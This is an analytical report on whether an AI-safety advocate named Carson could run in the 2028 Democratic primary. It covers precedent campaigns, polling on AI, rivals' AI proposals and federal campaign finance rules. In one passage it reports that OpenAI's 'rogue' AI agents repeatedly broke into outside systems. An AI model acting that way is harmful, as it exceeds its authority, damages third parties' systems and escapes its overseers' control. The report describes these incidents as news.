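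Some of these objections don't apply to Carson, because he has won elections in a conservative district, served in Iraq and run large government organizations. But he has the same trouble with Anthropic, and POLITICO's polling suggests that explaining how Anthropic differs from its competitors wouldn't help much, because Americans hardly distinguish them. Carson wouldn't satisfy forum members who insist on a pause either, since he has never called for one.

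Moskovitz's main advantage is his fortune. The law lets candidates spend unlimited amounts of their own money, so he could pay for a national campaign himself. Carson would have to raise small, capped donations from a very large number of people, or rely on outside groups that the Democratic Party wants its candidates to denounce.

### What earlier campaigns achieved

Six earlier campaigns tested parts of the donors' theory. Jay Inslee, Yang, Tom Steyer and Michael Bloomberg ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, and Will Hurd ran for the Republican one in 2024. Carrick Flynn ran in a Democratic primary for the House.

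| Candidate | Money | Result | Policy that rivals adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inslee (climate) | Raised over $5 million by June 2019 | Withdrew before voting | Much of his clean energy plan |
| Yang (automation) | Raised about $40 million | 2.8% in New Hampshire, no delegates | None of note |
| Steyer (climate, self-funded) | Spent about $340 million | 11% in South Carolina, no delegates | None of note |
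| Bloomberg (self-funded) | Spent over $1 billion | About 2.5 million votes and 60 delegates | None of note |
| Flynn (pandemics) | Super PAC spent over $10 million | Second, with 18% | None of note |
| Hurd (included AI) | Raised under $300,000 in his first nine days | Withdrew before voting | None of note |

Inslee, then governor of Washington, is the best precedent for gaining something without winning. He centered his campaign on climate change and published more than 200 pages of plans. He never got far above 1 percent in the polls and withdrew in August 2019. About two weeks later, Elizabeth Warren adopted his ten-year schedule for clean electricity, cars and buildings and credited him. Several of his former aides founded a climate group to promote his plans, and in July 2020 Joe Biden promised carbon-free electricity by 2035, the same date as Inslee's.

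Inslee deserves only part of the credit for Biden's promise, since Sanders's allies and young climate activists were pushing for similar policies. Congress never passed the 2035 requirement. Even so, his campaign achieved a lot for the few million dollars it cost.

Carson resembles Inslee in having detailed policies that a rival could copy. But Inslee was a sitting governor in a party that already cared a great deal about climate change, and other candidates wanted his voters when he dropped out. Warren also needed Inslee's help because his staff had done work that no other campaign had done. Carson's rivals may not need his help, because ARI has already published its blueprint and any Democrat can copy it whether or not he runs.

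Yang is closer to Carson in his subject and his obscurity. He was an unknown entrepreneur who warned that automation would destroy jobs and proposed paying every adult $1,000 a month. He outlasted several senators and governors, appeared in most of the debates, and became famous. None of the leading candidates adopted his basic income proposal. Congress sent most Americans checks in the spring of 2020, but it did so because of the pandemic and probably would have even if Yang had never run.

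harfe's verdict was that Yang drew attention without making a basic income popular among Democrats, and also without making it harder to argue for. That would be a tolerable outcome for Carson's donors, though a disappointing one. Reaching even that level would be difficult, because Yang had a simple promise that people could repeat to their friends and a large online following that gave in small amounts. Carson's best-known proposals are about federal examiners and product liability, and his most enthusiastic known supporters are rich.

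Bloomberg and Steyer are the clearest warning that heavy spending may not win a nomination. Bloomberg, who had been mayor of New York for 12 years, rose to third place in national polls through advertising before a debate in which Warren attacked him over his treatment of women. He won only American Samoa and withdrew the day after most of his target states voted, having spent roughly $400 per vote. Steyer's spending got him onto the debate stage, but he finished third in South Carolina after outspending everyone else there.

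Money can make an unknown candidate known and can probably get them into debates, but it could not make either man the nominee. Voters may like Carson better because he isn't a billionaire, but donations to his campaign would be capped, so his donors could not match Bloomberg's spending that way. A super PAC could try, but it would remind Democrats of what they disliked about Bloomberg.

Flynn's campaign is the most uncomfortable comparison, because much of the same movement paid for it. Flynn, a policy researcher who had worked on AI, ran in a new Oregon district on preventing pandemics. A super PAC funded by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him, an extraordinary amount for a House primary. He received about 13,000 votes, at more than $750 each, and lost two to one to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. The spending itself became an issue, and local Democrats asked why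 a cryptocurrency billionaire was so interested in their district.

Transformer wrote that effective altruists had learned from Flynn that money isn't everything. Carson is a much better candidate than Flynn, who had never held office, and AI is a better-known issue now than pandemic prevention was then. But Carson would also be a little-known candidate with unusually rich supporters from outside the party's usual circles, and his donors would again draw press coverage.

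Hurd's background is the closest match. He had been a CIA officer, a congressman from a competitive Texas district, and a member of OpenAI's board. The forum user dyusha happened to attend one of his New Hampshire events in the summer of 2023 and was astonished to hear him explain the alignment problem to about 15 people, including his own staff and a camerawoman. Hurd wanted the government to license AI models above a certain size. dyusha thought he had no chance of winning but wondered whether supporters could get him into a debate, where he might explain the danger better than anyone else.

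He needed 40,000 donors and at least 1 percent in several polls to qualify. He fell short, and he also refused to promise to support the eventual nominee, which was another condition. He withdrew that October and endorsed Nikki Haley. No leading Republican took up his licensing plan.

Hurd ran before most voters had thought much about AI, in a party that Donald Trump dominated and that Hurd openly criticized. He also had no network of AI donors to help him find 40,000 people willing to give a dollar. Carson would have advantages on all three counts. But Hurd had left Congress only two years before he ran, and still hardly anyone came to hear him.

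## Voters and rival Democrats on AI

The donors' bet depends on the salience of AI, meaning how much it matters to people when they choose a candidate. Most Americans now have a negative view of AI, but it is harder to tell how many of them vote based on it, and polls from the autumn of 2026 seem to differ widely on that.

### What voters think of AI

Two-thirds of midterm voters told NBC's exit poll that AI will harm society more than it helps, according to NDTV Profit. Adults as a whole were somewhat less negative in an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. Among Democrats, 63 percent called it bad, compared with 47 percent of Republicans. The November electorate leaned Democratic, which may explain part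 of the gap between the two polls.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September AP-NORC survey in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The same adults split almost evenly on whether AI was good or bad for them personally. Apparently many people benefit from AI and still distrust it. That should suit Carson, who wants strict rules for AI but not a ban.

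The share of voters who say they fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question's wording. David Shor, a prominent Democratic data analyst, reported in September that 64 percent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival," according to the newsletter thezvi. In the ABC poll, 33 percent overall and 40 percent of Democrats saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The ABC figure is the better measure of serious alarm, because someone could think AI is somewhat likely to pose a threat without seeing a high risk of extinction.

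More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 percent) or eliminating many jobs (65 percent). Sixty-two percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, which is close to Carson's worry about chatbots' effect on clear thinking.

### How much it matters when they vote

The most favorable figures for Carson's donors come from the NBC exit poll, in which 23 percent of voters said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the combined 56 percent as voters moved by "AI and data centers."

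That difference in wording matters because, if the question was about data centers, the 56 percent includes people who were thinking about their electricity bills and had no particular view of advanced AI. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also mentions only data centers, and reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. The television networks have long shared a single exit poll, so CBS and NBC are probably describing the same interviews with thousands of voters, on Election Day and in the weeks before it.

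Shor's September ranking looks much worse for the donors, with AI 22nd out of 39 issues in importance to voters, about tied with crime. Other polls fall between his ranking and the exit poll. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll on limiting data center construction, and Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) covers AI itself. The Associated Press asked voters to pick a single issue, and PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports the results.

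| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | To November 3, midterm voters | How much data centers affected the vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major factor |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Published November 3, registered voters | Importance of limiting data center construction | 42% very important or most important |
| Pew | Published October 8, registered voters | Importance of each of 16 issues | 44% called AI very important, 11th place |
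| Shor | September, voters | Importance of 39 issues | AI 22nd |
| AP Voter Poll | Published November 3, voters | The one most important issue | Economy about 40%, democracy about 30% |

The polls disagree mostly because they asked different questions. Pew let people rate each issue separately, so they could call AI very important without ranking it above anything else. The average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important, based on the sum of Pew's percentages. The AP question made voters choose, and only about three in ten chose an issue other than the economy or democracy. When Pew asked people to name their concerns in their own words, government ethics came second with 9 percent, according to Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026), so no more than 9 percent can have named AI.

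A voter could therefore tell exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor and still have a dozen bigger concerns. Timing probably matters too, because Shor's figures came before the last weeks of the campaign, when many candidates were attacking data centers. AI was also rising quickly on his list. In an early 2026 presentation, his firm, Blue Rose Research (2026), ranked AI 29th out of the same number of issues, though its importance had grown more over the previous year than any other issue's.

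On this evidence, AI was a middling but rising issue in 2026. It tied with crime, which candidates regularly run on, but it was far from the "deeply salient" issue that POLITICO's source expects it to be in 2028.

Democratic primary voters care more about AI than the country does. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of people supporting Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 percent of those supporting Republicans. AI still ranked only ninth among the Democrats' issues, below environment and climate policy, which 66 percent called very important. Jay Inslee ran on climate in the 2020 Democratic primary and withdrew before voting began.

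By contrast, in a Hart Research survey of 3,011 likely primary voters, 91 percent wanted the Democratic nominee to have an AI plan, 88 percent wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year, and 76 percent wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI alongside Washington. Hart conducted the survey between October 26 and November 3 in the early primary states of South Carolina, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia. Axios reported the results, and the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo summarized them.

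These results show support for Carson's policies, including his defense of state laws. They are weaker evidence about how people will vote, because hardly anyone would tell a pollster that a future president should have no plan for a subject in the news. The results also reached party strategists through an event run by Who Decides, which campaigns for AI regulation and wants candidates to think the issue is important.

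### What raised attention

Data centers did the most to make AI a campaign issue, because people can see them and argue about them at a town meeting. In the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed building one in their community. By one count, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers and rejected restrictions only in Harwood, North Dakota. NDTV Profit instead counted 43 cities that voted for limits.

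People's reasons for opposing data centers are less helpful to an AI safety candidate. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent of whom opposed local data centers. When the researchers asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

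The researchers also found that opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democrats, after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. That doesn't prove data centers changed anyone's vote, since people often adopt the positions of a candidate they already prefer. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked the issue below immigration and the cost of living.

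Hacking made the danger of AI itself more concrete. NDTV Profit mentions a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks during the year. The incidents that most alarmed Congress involved AI agents acting on their own. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) says OpenAI's "rogue" agents had repeatedly broken into outside systems. thezvi treats a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as the start of a new phase of public concern.

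Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had joined in May after years at OpenAI, where he worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..."

Most of the 22 elected officials who answered him within a day were Democrats, according to the newsletter thinkbigpicture (2026). They included five possible presidential candidates: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, Senators Mark Kelly, Chris Murphy and Chris Van Hollen, and Representative Ro Khanna. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, went further than most and called for a pause in AI development the day after the resignation. He said the AI regulator his campaign had proposed in July, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration,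 was not enough.

Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week that month as in the previous year. Coxon probably caused much of the increase, but other events followed soon after. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on September 12 urging the industry to slow down, and two days later President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax."

The change in Congress was obvious to people who had been trying to get meetings there. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, had arranged to see one representative that month. He estimated that at least six members came by, asking questions like "How much time do we have?"

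Trump's response also made the issue more partisan. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of the Democratic group Tomorrow Together, said voters had begun the election cycle not knowing which party to trust on AI and now leaned toward the Democrats (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). Flaherty has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the shift helps any Democrat who runs on AI.

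AI remained an issue after the midterms. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on November 12, and its board soon reinstated him under pressure from Trump. According to thinkbigpicture, there were also reports that the administration had helped send advanced chips to suppliers of the Chinese military. Senators Raphael Warnock and Ruben Gallego, both possible candidates, criticized Huang. Carson has argued for tighter chip exports for years, so he could speak about the scandal with some authority, but others spoke about it first.

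### Where the likely candidates stand

No leading Democrat had declared for president by the end of November. Governor Gavin Newsom of California said he had not decided whether to run. He also said AI regulation should be "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement, for anyone running, according to Datoc (2026) in *Newsom says AI regulation should be 'table stakes' for any 2028 candidate*.

Many of the others had reached the same view only recently. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible candidates about Senator Bernie Sanders's call to stop building machines that people can't control (*2028ers dodge Bernie's AI pause*, 2026). None embraced it, and only one answered directly. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing the idea: "A pause is fine — but then what?"

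By December most of them had said something more definite.

| Possible candidate | Main proposals or actions on AI |
|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom | Use California's safety laws as the national model or minimum; explore requiring a "kill switch" in the most advanced models |
| Ro Khanna | A federal agency; criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models; whistleblower protection; the Sanders-Casar bill; a data center pause in three states |
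| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Strict safety standards; public oversight; the Sanders-Casar bill; a moratorium on data centers |
| Pete Buttigieg | Federal rules like those for nuclear power and aviation; a kill switch |
| JB Pritzker | Immediate action by Washington and the industry; no more state tax breaks for data centers |
| Chris Murphy | Regulation that lets research continue safely |
| Mark Kelly | A tax on leading AI companies to pay for retraining, unemployment benefits and infrastructure |
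| Ruben Gallego | Public jobs for people displaced by AI, paid for by an AI tax |
| Wes Moore | A Maryland framework covering public protection, workers and children |
| Chris Van Hollen, Cory Booker | Making data centers cover their own energy costs |

Khanna and Buttigieg both compare AI to nuclear power and aircraft, where a federal agency must approve a design before anyone uses it. Khanna's proposal is stronger because it would make releasing a model without certification a crime. Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, wants rules that regulators could change as often as every 30 days. He has said less about who would test models or what tests they would have to pass.

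Newsom has done the most in office. He signed two AI safety bills the day after Coxon resigned, and on September 18 he ordered the state to speed up two recent AI laws. He also convened an expert commission that is proposing standards for safety tests, independent oversight and mandatory incident reports, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. An opponent could bring up his veto of Scott Wiener's bill. Newsom would answer that he has since signed several AI laws, and no other likely candidate governs the state where most of the leading companies are based.

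Kelly and Gallego focus on jobs. Kelly's fund would help people find new work or get by while they look. Gallego would have the government employ them, as it did in the New Deal. His plan is a more serious answer if AI leaves too few private jobs to retrain for, but it would cost far more. Both plans depend on a tax that AI companies would fight.

Ocasio-Cortez is leading a House bill for a moratorium on data centers, while Khanna supports a pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had promoted data centers, restricted them by executive order in August. Voter opinion helps explain these positions. In Pew's survey, 75 percent of Democratic voters said they disliked leaders who support data centers near them, and 5 percent said they liked such leaders.

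### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, goes further than anything else in the table. It would ban developing superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Thinkbigpicture dates the bill to September 23, but a Common Dreams article from two weeks earlier, about the reaction to Coxon, describes it as already introduced. The bill may not have been a response to Coxon, and the book Soares co-wrote had already persuaded Casar of the danger.

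The bill defines superintelligence as either AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Both definitions would be difficult to apply. Models already outperform people at many kinds of work, so a regulator would have to decide how many domains make "most." Under the second definition, the regulator would have to judge whether a model could cause such harm before it did. A ban would therefore need expert examiners and repeated tests, which are the center of Carson's plan.

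A month after no possible candidate would endorse Sanders's pause, Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez had both co-sponsored a bill containing one. But they don't give the danger equal weight. Ocasio-Cortez told supporters that safety concerns "must be taken seriously," then argued that the greatest threat to humanity was "the tech oligarchs themselves." She could support the ban mainly because she distrusts the companies, and many primary voters may find that more persuasive than a warning about the technology.

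### What room this leaves for Carson

Carson would enter a race with no clear favorite. In a CNN poll of 1,701 adults from October 15 to 18, 64 percent could not name anyone they wanted to see run, and Newsom led the Democrats named with 3 percent, according to Fakti's *CNN: Only 40% Are Looking Forward to the 2028 Election*. When pollsters read out names to Democrats and people leaning Democratic, 27 percent said they would be excited to support Kamala Harris, and 27 percent said the same of Ocasio-Cortez. Buttigieg got 26 percent, and Newsom and Kelly got 22 percent each.

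Carson does not appear in Fakti's account of the results. More than half of the Democratic group said they did not know enough about Jon Ossoff, a sitting senator then running in one of the country's most-watched races, so Carson would probably be unknown to almost all of them. POLITICO cited no poll numbers or betting odds for him. On December 1, more than two weeks after POLITICO's story, the AI publication Transformer published Stokel-Walker's guide to eight leading possible candidates, which did not include Carson.

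The candidates on such lists have already taken most of the obvious positions, which is a problem for Carson. Voters who want a ban can choose Khanna or Ocasio-Cortez. Those angry about data centers will find his demand that the companies cover their own costs fairly mild, and Van Hollen and Booker already support it. Kelly and Gallego have more definite proposals than he does for voters worried about losing their jobs to AI. Newsom wants state laws to be a minimum for federal rules, which is close to Carson's position on preemption.

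Khanna is the most awkward rival for Carson because their positions on AI overlap so much. Khanna would create a regulator and require models to pass its review, and he represents Silicon Valley in Congress. Carson could argue that a ban on superintelligence is too vague to enforce and that his own plan would work sooner. That argument might win over cautious Democrats, but it would probably push the voters most frightened of AI toward Khanna.

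Carson could still set himself apart, mostly on detail. None of the plans in the table is as specific as he is about inspecting models that a company uses only internally, or about how long the government could halt a model before a judge reviewed the order. These questions are important, and Buttigieg's kill switch can't be judged without answers to them. Few primary voters will choose a candidate based on them, although a moderator or a well-informed opponent could make them matter more.

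Liability is perhaps his best chance to stand out. Letting families sue over harm from a chatbot is easy to explain, and most of the other likely candidates have not made it central to their plans. Ocasio-Cortez, though, wants to use existing laws to hold companies accountable. The issue might also help him beyond the primary. After a Senate hearing on rogue AI in September, one observer quoted by thezvi wrote that every senator there seemed to want much tougher liability for developers.

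He could also claim to have been right early. He was arguing for federal testing when Newsom was still balancing safety against the industry's interests and Shapiro was welcoming data centers. Voters sometimes reward this, as they did with Obama's early opposition to the Iraq War. But most of Carson's rivals can adopt stricter AI rules now, whereas Clinton could not take back her vote for the war.

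His connection to Anthropic would undercut the claim anyway. In the Hart poll, 83 percent of likely primary voters wanted the nominee to refuse money from AI companies. Even if Carson's campaign refused it, it would still have to explain Anthropic's gifts to his nonprofit. Few voters see the company as different from its competitors, and in POLITICO's polling more Americans thought Amodei was a Republican than a Democrat.

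## Campaign finance law and the Democratic Party's debate rules

The donors encouraging Carson may have enough money for a presidential campaign, but federal law lets each of them give him only a few thousand dollars. Larger sums would have to go through outside groups. Carson would have more trouble using these groups than most candidates would, because he helped found some of them and the Democratic Party now expects its candidates to denounce them.

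### When exploring a run becomes running

Carson could become a candidate under federal law without announcing anything. Before he decides, he may "test the waters" to find out whether a campaign is feasible. The FEC's *Testing the waters for possible candidacy* gives polls, travel and phone calls as examples. He can spend any amount on these without registering, but he has to raise the money under the same rules as a campaign. No donor may exceed the legal limit, and corporations, labor unions, federal contractors and foreign nationals may not give at all. If he ran, his campaign would have to list all of this money in its first report, but the public might never learn who gave it if he decided not to run.

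If Carson decides to run, everything he has raised or spent counts toward a $5,000 threshold. Once he exceeds it, he is a candidate and has 15 days to file a statement naming his campaign committee, according to the FEC's *House, Senate and presidential candidate registration*. The committee then has 10 days to register.

The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2015-09* (2015), requested by two Democratic super PACs, says that someone who has already spent more than $5,000 on exploring a run becomes a candidate once they decide to run, even if they keep the decision private. Telling reporters, directly or through an adviser, that an announcement will come on a certain date has the same effect, and retracting the statement generally doesn't undo it. Exploring for a long time can be evidence of a decision but doesn't prove one.

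POLITICO's careful wording, that Carson was likely to run but had made no final decision, helps him somewhat under campaign finance law. If an authorized adviser had instead promised a February announcement, and Carson had already spent more than $5,000 on polling, he would have become a candidate the day the adviser said so.

Supporters' fundraising or spending could also make Carson a candidate, even if he hadn't started a campaign. If a group raised or spent more than $5,000 on his behalf and the FEC notified him, he would become a candidate unless he disavowed the activity in writing within 30 days.

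Polling is probably where he could most easily make a mistake. Public First Action can pay for polls about AI policy, but a problem could arise if it added questions about how Carson would do in South Carolina and he used the answers to decide whether to run. Under the 2015 opinion, groups that raise money outside the federal limits may not pay for such exploration if the person goes on to run. The commissioners could not agree on what happens if the person never runs. National Law Review's *Federal Election Commission Provides Some Answers to Candidates and Super PACs* concludes that this seems to rule out help from both super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Carson's travel for ARI needs similar care. A speech about chip exports is part of his job, but meeting local party leaders on the same trip to discuss 2028 would be harder to explain.

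### Raising $20 million from capped donations

For the 2025–26 elections, a person could give a federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. All the presidential primaries together count as one election. The FEC adjusts the limit for inflation every two years, so the limit for 2027–28 should be slightly higher. It normally publishes the new figure early in the odd-numbered year. Carson could spend the general election money only if he won the nomination.

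To raise $20 million for the primaries, about half of what Andrew Yang raised for the 2020 race, Carson would need 5,715 people to give the $3,500 maximum.

AI company employees are the obvious first source of donations for Carson. According to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations to federal campaigns by the end of March 2026, totaling more than $880,000. The donors averaged a little over $12,500 each, which implies there were about 70 of them. If all 70 gave Carson the maximum, he would have $245,000, or about 1 percent of his goal. Even the whole $880,000 would be less than 5 percent of it. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth just over $300,000.

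These figures predate the autumn's alarm about AI. The number of willing donors has probably grown since, but it would still have to grow enormously. The law also encourages rich donors to support many candidates, because it limits how much they can give each candidate but not how many they can support. The most generous Anthropic employee gave more than $146,000 across several campaigns. Alex Bores received $186,000 from the company's staff, a large sum for a House race but a tiny one for a presidential race. If Anthropic's shares made its employees ten times richer, they could fund many more House candidates, but the legal limit on what each could give Carson would stay the same.

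Direct donations, or hard money, are worth more to a campaign than the same amount in a super PAC. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs the advocacy group Alliance for SecureAI, told Transformer that a campaign can use hard money to pay its own staff and control its own message. A super PAC couldn't, for example, hire organizers in Nevada for Carson's campaign. Steinhauser wants a campaign to have all the hard money it needs before outside groups start to help. Carson would probably have to rely on outside groups first, unless tens of thousands of people sent him small donations.

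### Could Public First support its co-founder?

The ban on super PACs coordinating with candidates is one obstacle. If Carson asked a super PAC for an advertisement or helped plan it, the law would treat the cost as a donation to his campaign, which super PACs may not make. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic super PAC, so he knows its plans and consultants. He would at least have to leave the network and stop discussing election strategy with the people who run it.

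A second rule would still apply if Carson resigned from Public First, because he co-founded it. Section 30125(e) of title 52 of the U.S. Code covers any group that a candidate directly or indirectly "established, financed, maintained or controlled." Such a group may raise and spend money on federal elections only within the ordinary limits. For most political committees, those limits are $5,000 a year from each person and nothing from corporations.

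If the rule applies, it would stop the network from helping Carson. It covers spending on any federal election, so Jobs and Democracy also could not use its large donations in House and Senate races. Donors who persuaded Carson to run might therefore shut down most of the political operation they had paid for, just before the 2028 congressional elections. Public First Action could keep lobbying and advertising about AI policy in general, but the rule also covers advertisements that promote or attack a federal candidate, so it might prohibit an ad like the one praising Josh Gottheimer.

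Carson's lawyers could argue that he was not a candidate when he founded the network and did not create it to elect himself. The first point has a precedent against it. In 2007, the FEC decided that the rule covered a committee that Senator Claire McCaskill of Missouri had set up for a state campaign years before she won her Senate seat. A statement on the 2015 opinion, published by the FEC (2015), cites this decision and notes that nobody has overturned it.

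The second half is stronger because McCaskill's committee existed to elect her, while Public First has spent its money on other people. However, the law applies to groups that a candidate established, whatever their purpose.

FEC regulations let a founder ask for a ruling that his connection to a group has ended. He must show that they cut all material ties two years earlier. If Carson had left on the day POLITICO published its story, the two years would end on November 13, 2028, six days after the election.

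The commissioners have never agreed on how the rule applies to a super PAC that a future candidate helps create. According to the FEC's summary of the opinion, *AO 2015-09* (2015), they lacked the four votes needed to decide whether such a group must stop taking unlimited donations once the person runs. They also split on whether it could use campaign plans the person had shared before becoming a candidate, or footage shot with the person in a studio.

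The super PACs' request, published by the FEC, described politicians who had set up super PACs while saying they were not yet candidates, and it cited coverage of Jeb Bush. Carson would not be the first to do this, but the fact that others weren't punished doesn't make it legal.

### The Rick Scott case

The closest court case concerns Rick Scott, a Republican who was governor of Florida when he became chairman of New Republican, a super PAC, in May 2017. Campaign Legal Center's *Opposing Special Interest Loopholes in Campaign Finance Law Enforcement* gives the accusers' account. The super PAC had made no independent expenditures since 2014 and had received no contributions for over a year. Scott brought in his own allies and said the group would support President Trump's policies and rebrand the Republican Party. It raised more than $1 million by year's end and another $1.2 million in early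 2018, but it didn't advertise for anyone.

Scott gave up the chair in December 2017, according to a news story on End Citizens United's website, and announced a Senate campaign the following April. That same day, New Republican put up a new website, where it said its purpose was to elect him. It spent more than $29 million on the race, which Scott won.

End Citizens United, a group that campaigns for tighter political money rules, complained to the FEC in 2018. It accused Scott of registering late, and the super PAC of raising unlimited money while under a candidate's control and of coordinating with his campaign. According to the FEC, the commissioners split 3–3 in May 2021 and closed the file. The commissioners who voted against proceeding on the first two charges cited the cost of an investigation and the agency's backlog. They also found no reason to believe that the super PAC and the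 campaign had coordinated illegally.

The group sued and lost twice. In January 2024 an appeals panel in Washington held that courts could not review the FEC's choice to drop the first charges, and that the agency's decision on coordination was lawful. In October the full appeals court threw out that judgment, agreed to rehear the case, and scheduled the argument for February 25, 2025 (Campaign Legal Center's *Oral Arguments Begin in Case That Could Close Campaign Finance Loopholes*). Campaign Legal Center, whose sister organization represents End Citizens United, lists the case as active.

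Carson could take some comfort from this, since Scott has served in the Senate for years without paying a penalty. But the courts have mostly considered when they can review an FEC decision, and none has said that a candidate may run a super PAC and then benefit from its unlimited money. Carson's position is somewhat worse on the facts, because he helped create his group, while Scott took over an existing one and left it before he declared.

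### A new super PAC

The legally safest way for donors to spend large sums supporting Carson is to set up a separate super PAC. If they founded it without him, ran it without his advice and raised the money themselves, the rule on groups that a candidate established would not apply.

Carson could undermine a super PAC devoted to him by helping it too early. According to the 2015 statement published by the FEC, the commissioners generally agreed that a possible candidate's heavy involvement with such a super PAC may be evidence that he has already decided to run. Carson would then have to register, and the super PAC would have the same problem as Public First.

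Public First could also ruin the new group by funding it. If Public First Action transferred several million dollars to the group, a rival could argue that Carson had indirectly financed it. The group's founders would do better to ask each of the original donors for a separate check. Anthropic's $40 million would be off limits in any case, and some donors might not want a super PAC to disclose their names.

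The new super PAC would need experienced staff, and many people who know how to campaign on AI work for Public First. Someone who planned strategy with Carson in January and joined the super PAC in March would know his plans. The commissioners split on whether a super PAC may use such knowledge, so a cautious lawyer would probably tell it not to hire anyone who had helped Carson explore a run.

As a candidate, Carson could still appear at the super PAC's fundraising events. The 2015 opinion allowed candidates to attend and speak as special guests, provided they didn't ask for more than the law lets them raise and the invitations made this clear. It also let a candidate's fundraisers collect large checks for a general Democratic super PAC, as long as they did so on their own and at different times from their fundraising for the candidate. The commissioners again failed to agree on whether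 they could do the same for a super PAC devoted to their own candidate.

### Who would enforce the law

At the start of December 2026, the FEC could not have acted on a campaign finance complaint because it needs four commissioners to make decisions and had only two, both Democrats. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that since May 2025 the agency had been unable to open investigations, issue fines or give candidates formal legal advice. Its staff could still publish reports and accept complaints. The backlog of cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year.

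The FEC may soon have enough members to act. On December 1 a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, expects the Senate to confirm them before Democrats take control early next year. The FEC would then have two members from each party, and all four would have to agree before it could do anything. It split evenly over Rick Scott when it had six members, so it is unlikely to settle the question for Carson quickly with four.

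If someone filed a complaint about Carson in 2027, the commissioners would be unlikely to decide it before the 2028 election. They took nearly three years to decide the complaint about Scott. A complaint is still pending against Dean Phillips, the congressman who challenged President Biden for the 2024 nomination, over alleged coordination with a super PAC, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*. Phillips denies wrongdoing.

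Adav Noti, the director of Campaign Legal Center and a former FEC lawyer, told CBS News that the standstill has produced "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see." His group filed a complaint in September 2026 accusing Trump of illegally controlling MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports him. Carson's advisers might conclude that the risk is small.

Relying on the FEC's inability to act would be a bigger gamble than it looks. The Justice Department can prosecute knowing violations without waiting for the FEC, and it works for an administration that is openly hostile to AI safety groups. Complainants can also go to court when the FEC fails to act, and sometimes they can then sue the accused directly. Even if none of this happened, Carson would look bad if his campaign depended on a regulator that couldn't hold a meeting, because he wants examiners to hold AI companies to strict rules.

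The lack of a working FEC also hurts a candidate who wants to obey the law. Carson could ask the FEC whether Public First may keep working in congressional races if he runs, and an official answer would protect the network. However, the FEC cannot issue one until the Senate confirms the nominees.

### The Democratic Party's pledge

On November 23, 2026, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) added its own requirement that candidates sign a Fair Campaign Practices Pledge to take part in its primary debates (DNC, 2026). Ken Martin, the party's chair, had been working toward a similar measure since August 2025. *DNC chair takes steps to restrict corporate and dark money* (John, 2025) reported that he wanted a party panel to look for enforceable ways to keep such money out of the presidential primaries. Senator Bernie Sanders and other progressives had demanded this for years, and heavy spending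 by cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups had strengthened their case.

According to Truthout, candidates who sign the pledge may not ask super PACs or 501(c)(4) groups to spend money on their behalf. They must denounce any such spending on television, radio, online, billboard or mail ads. This includes ads attacking their Democratic rivals, according to HuffPost's *2028 Dem Presidential Candidates Must Disavow Super PACs To Make Debate Stage*. The pledge doesn't apply to the general election. It also exempts ads that discuss only a policy issue or target only a Republican, according to Libnanews.

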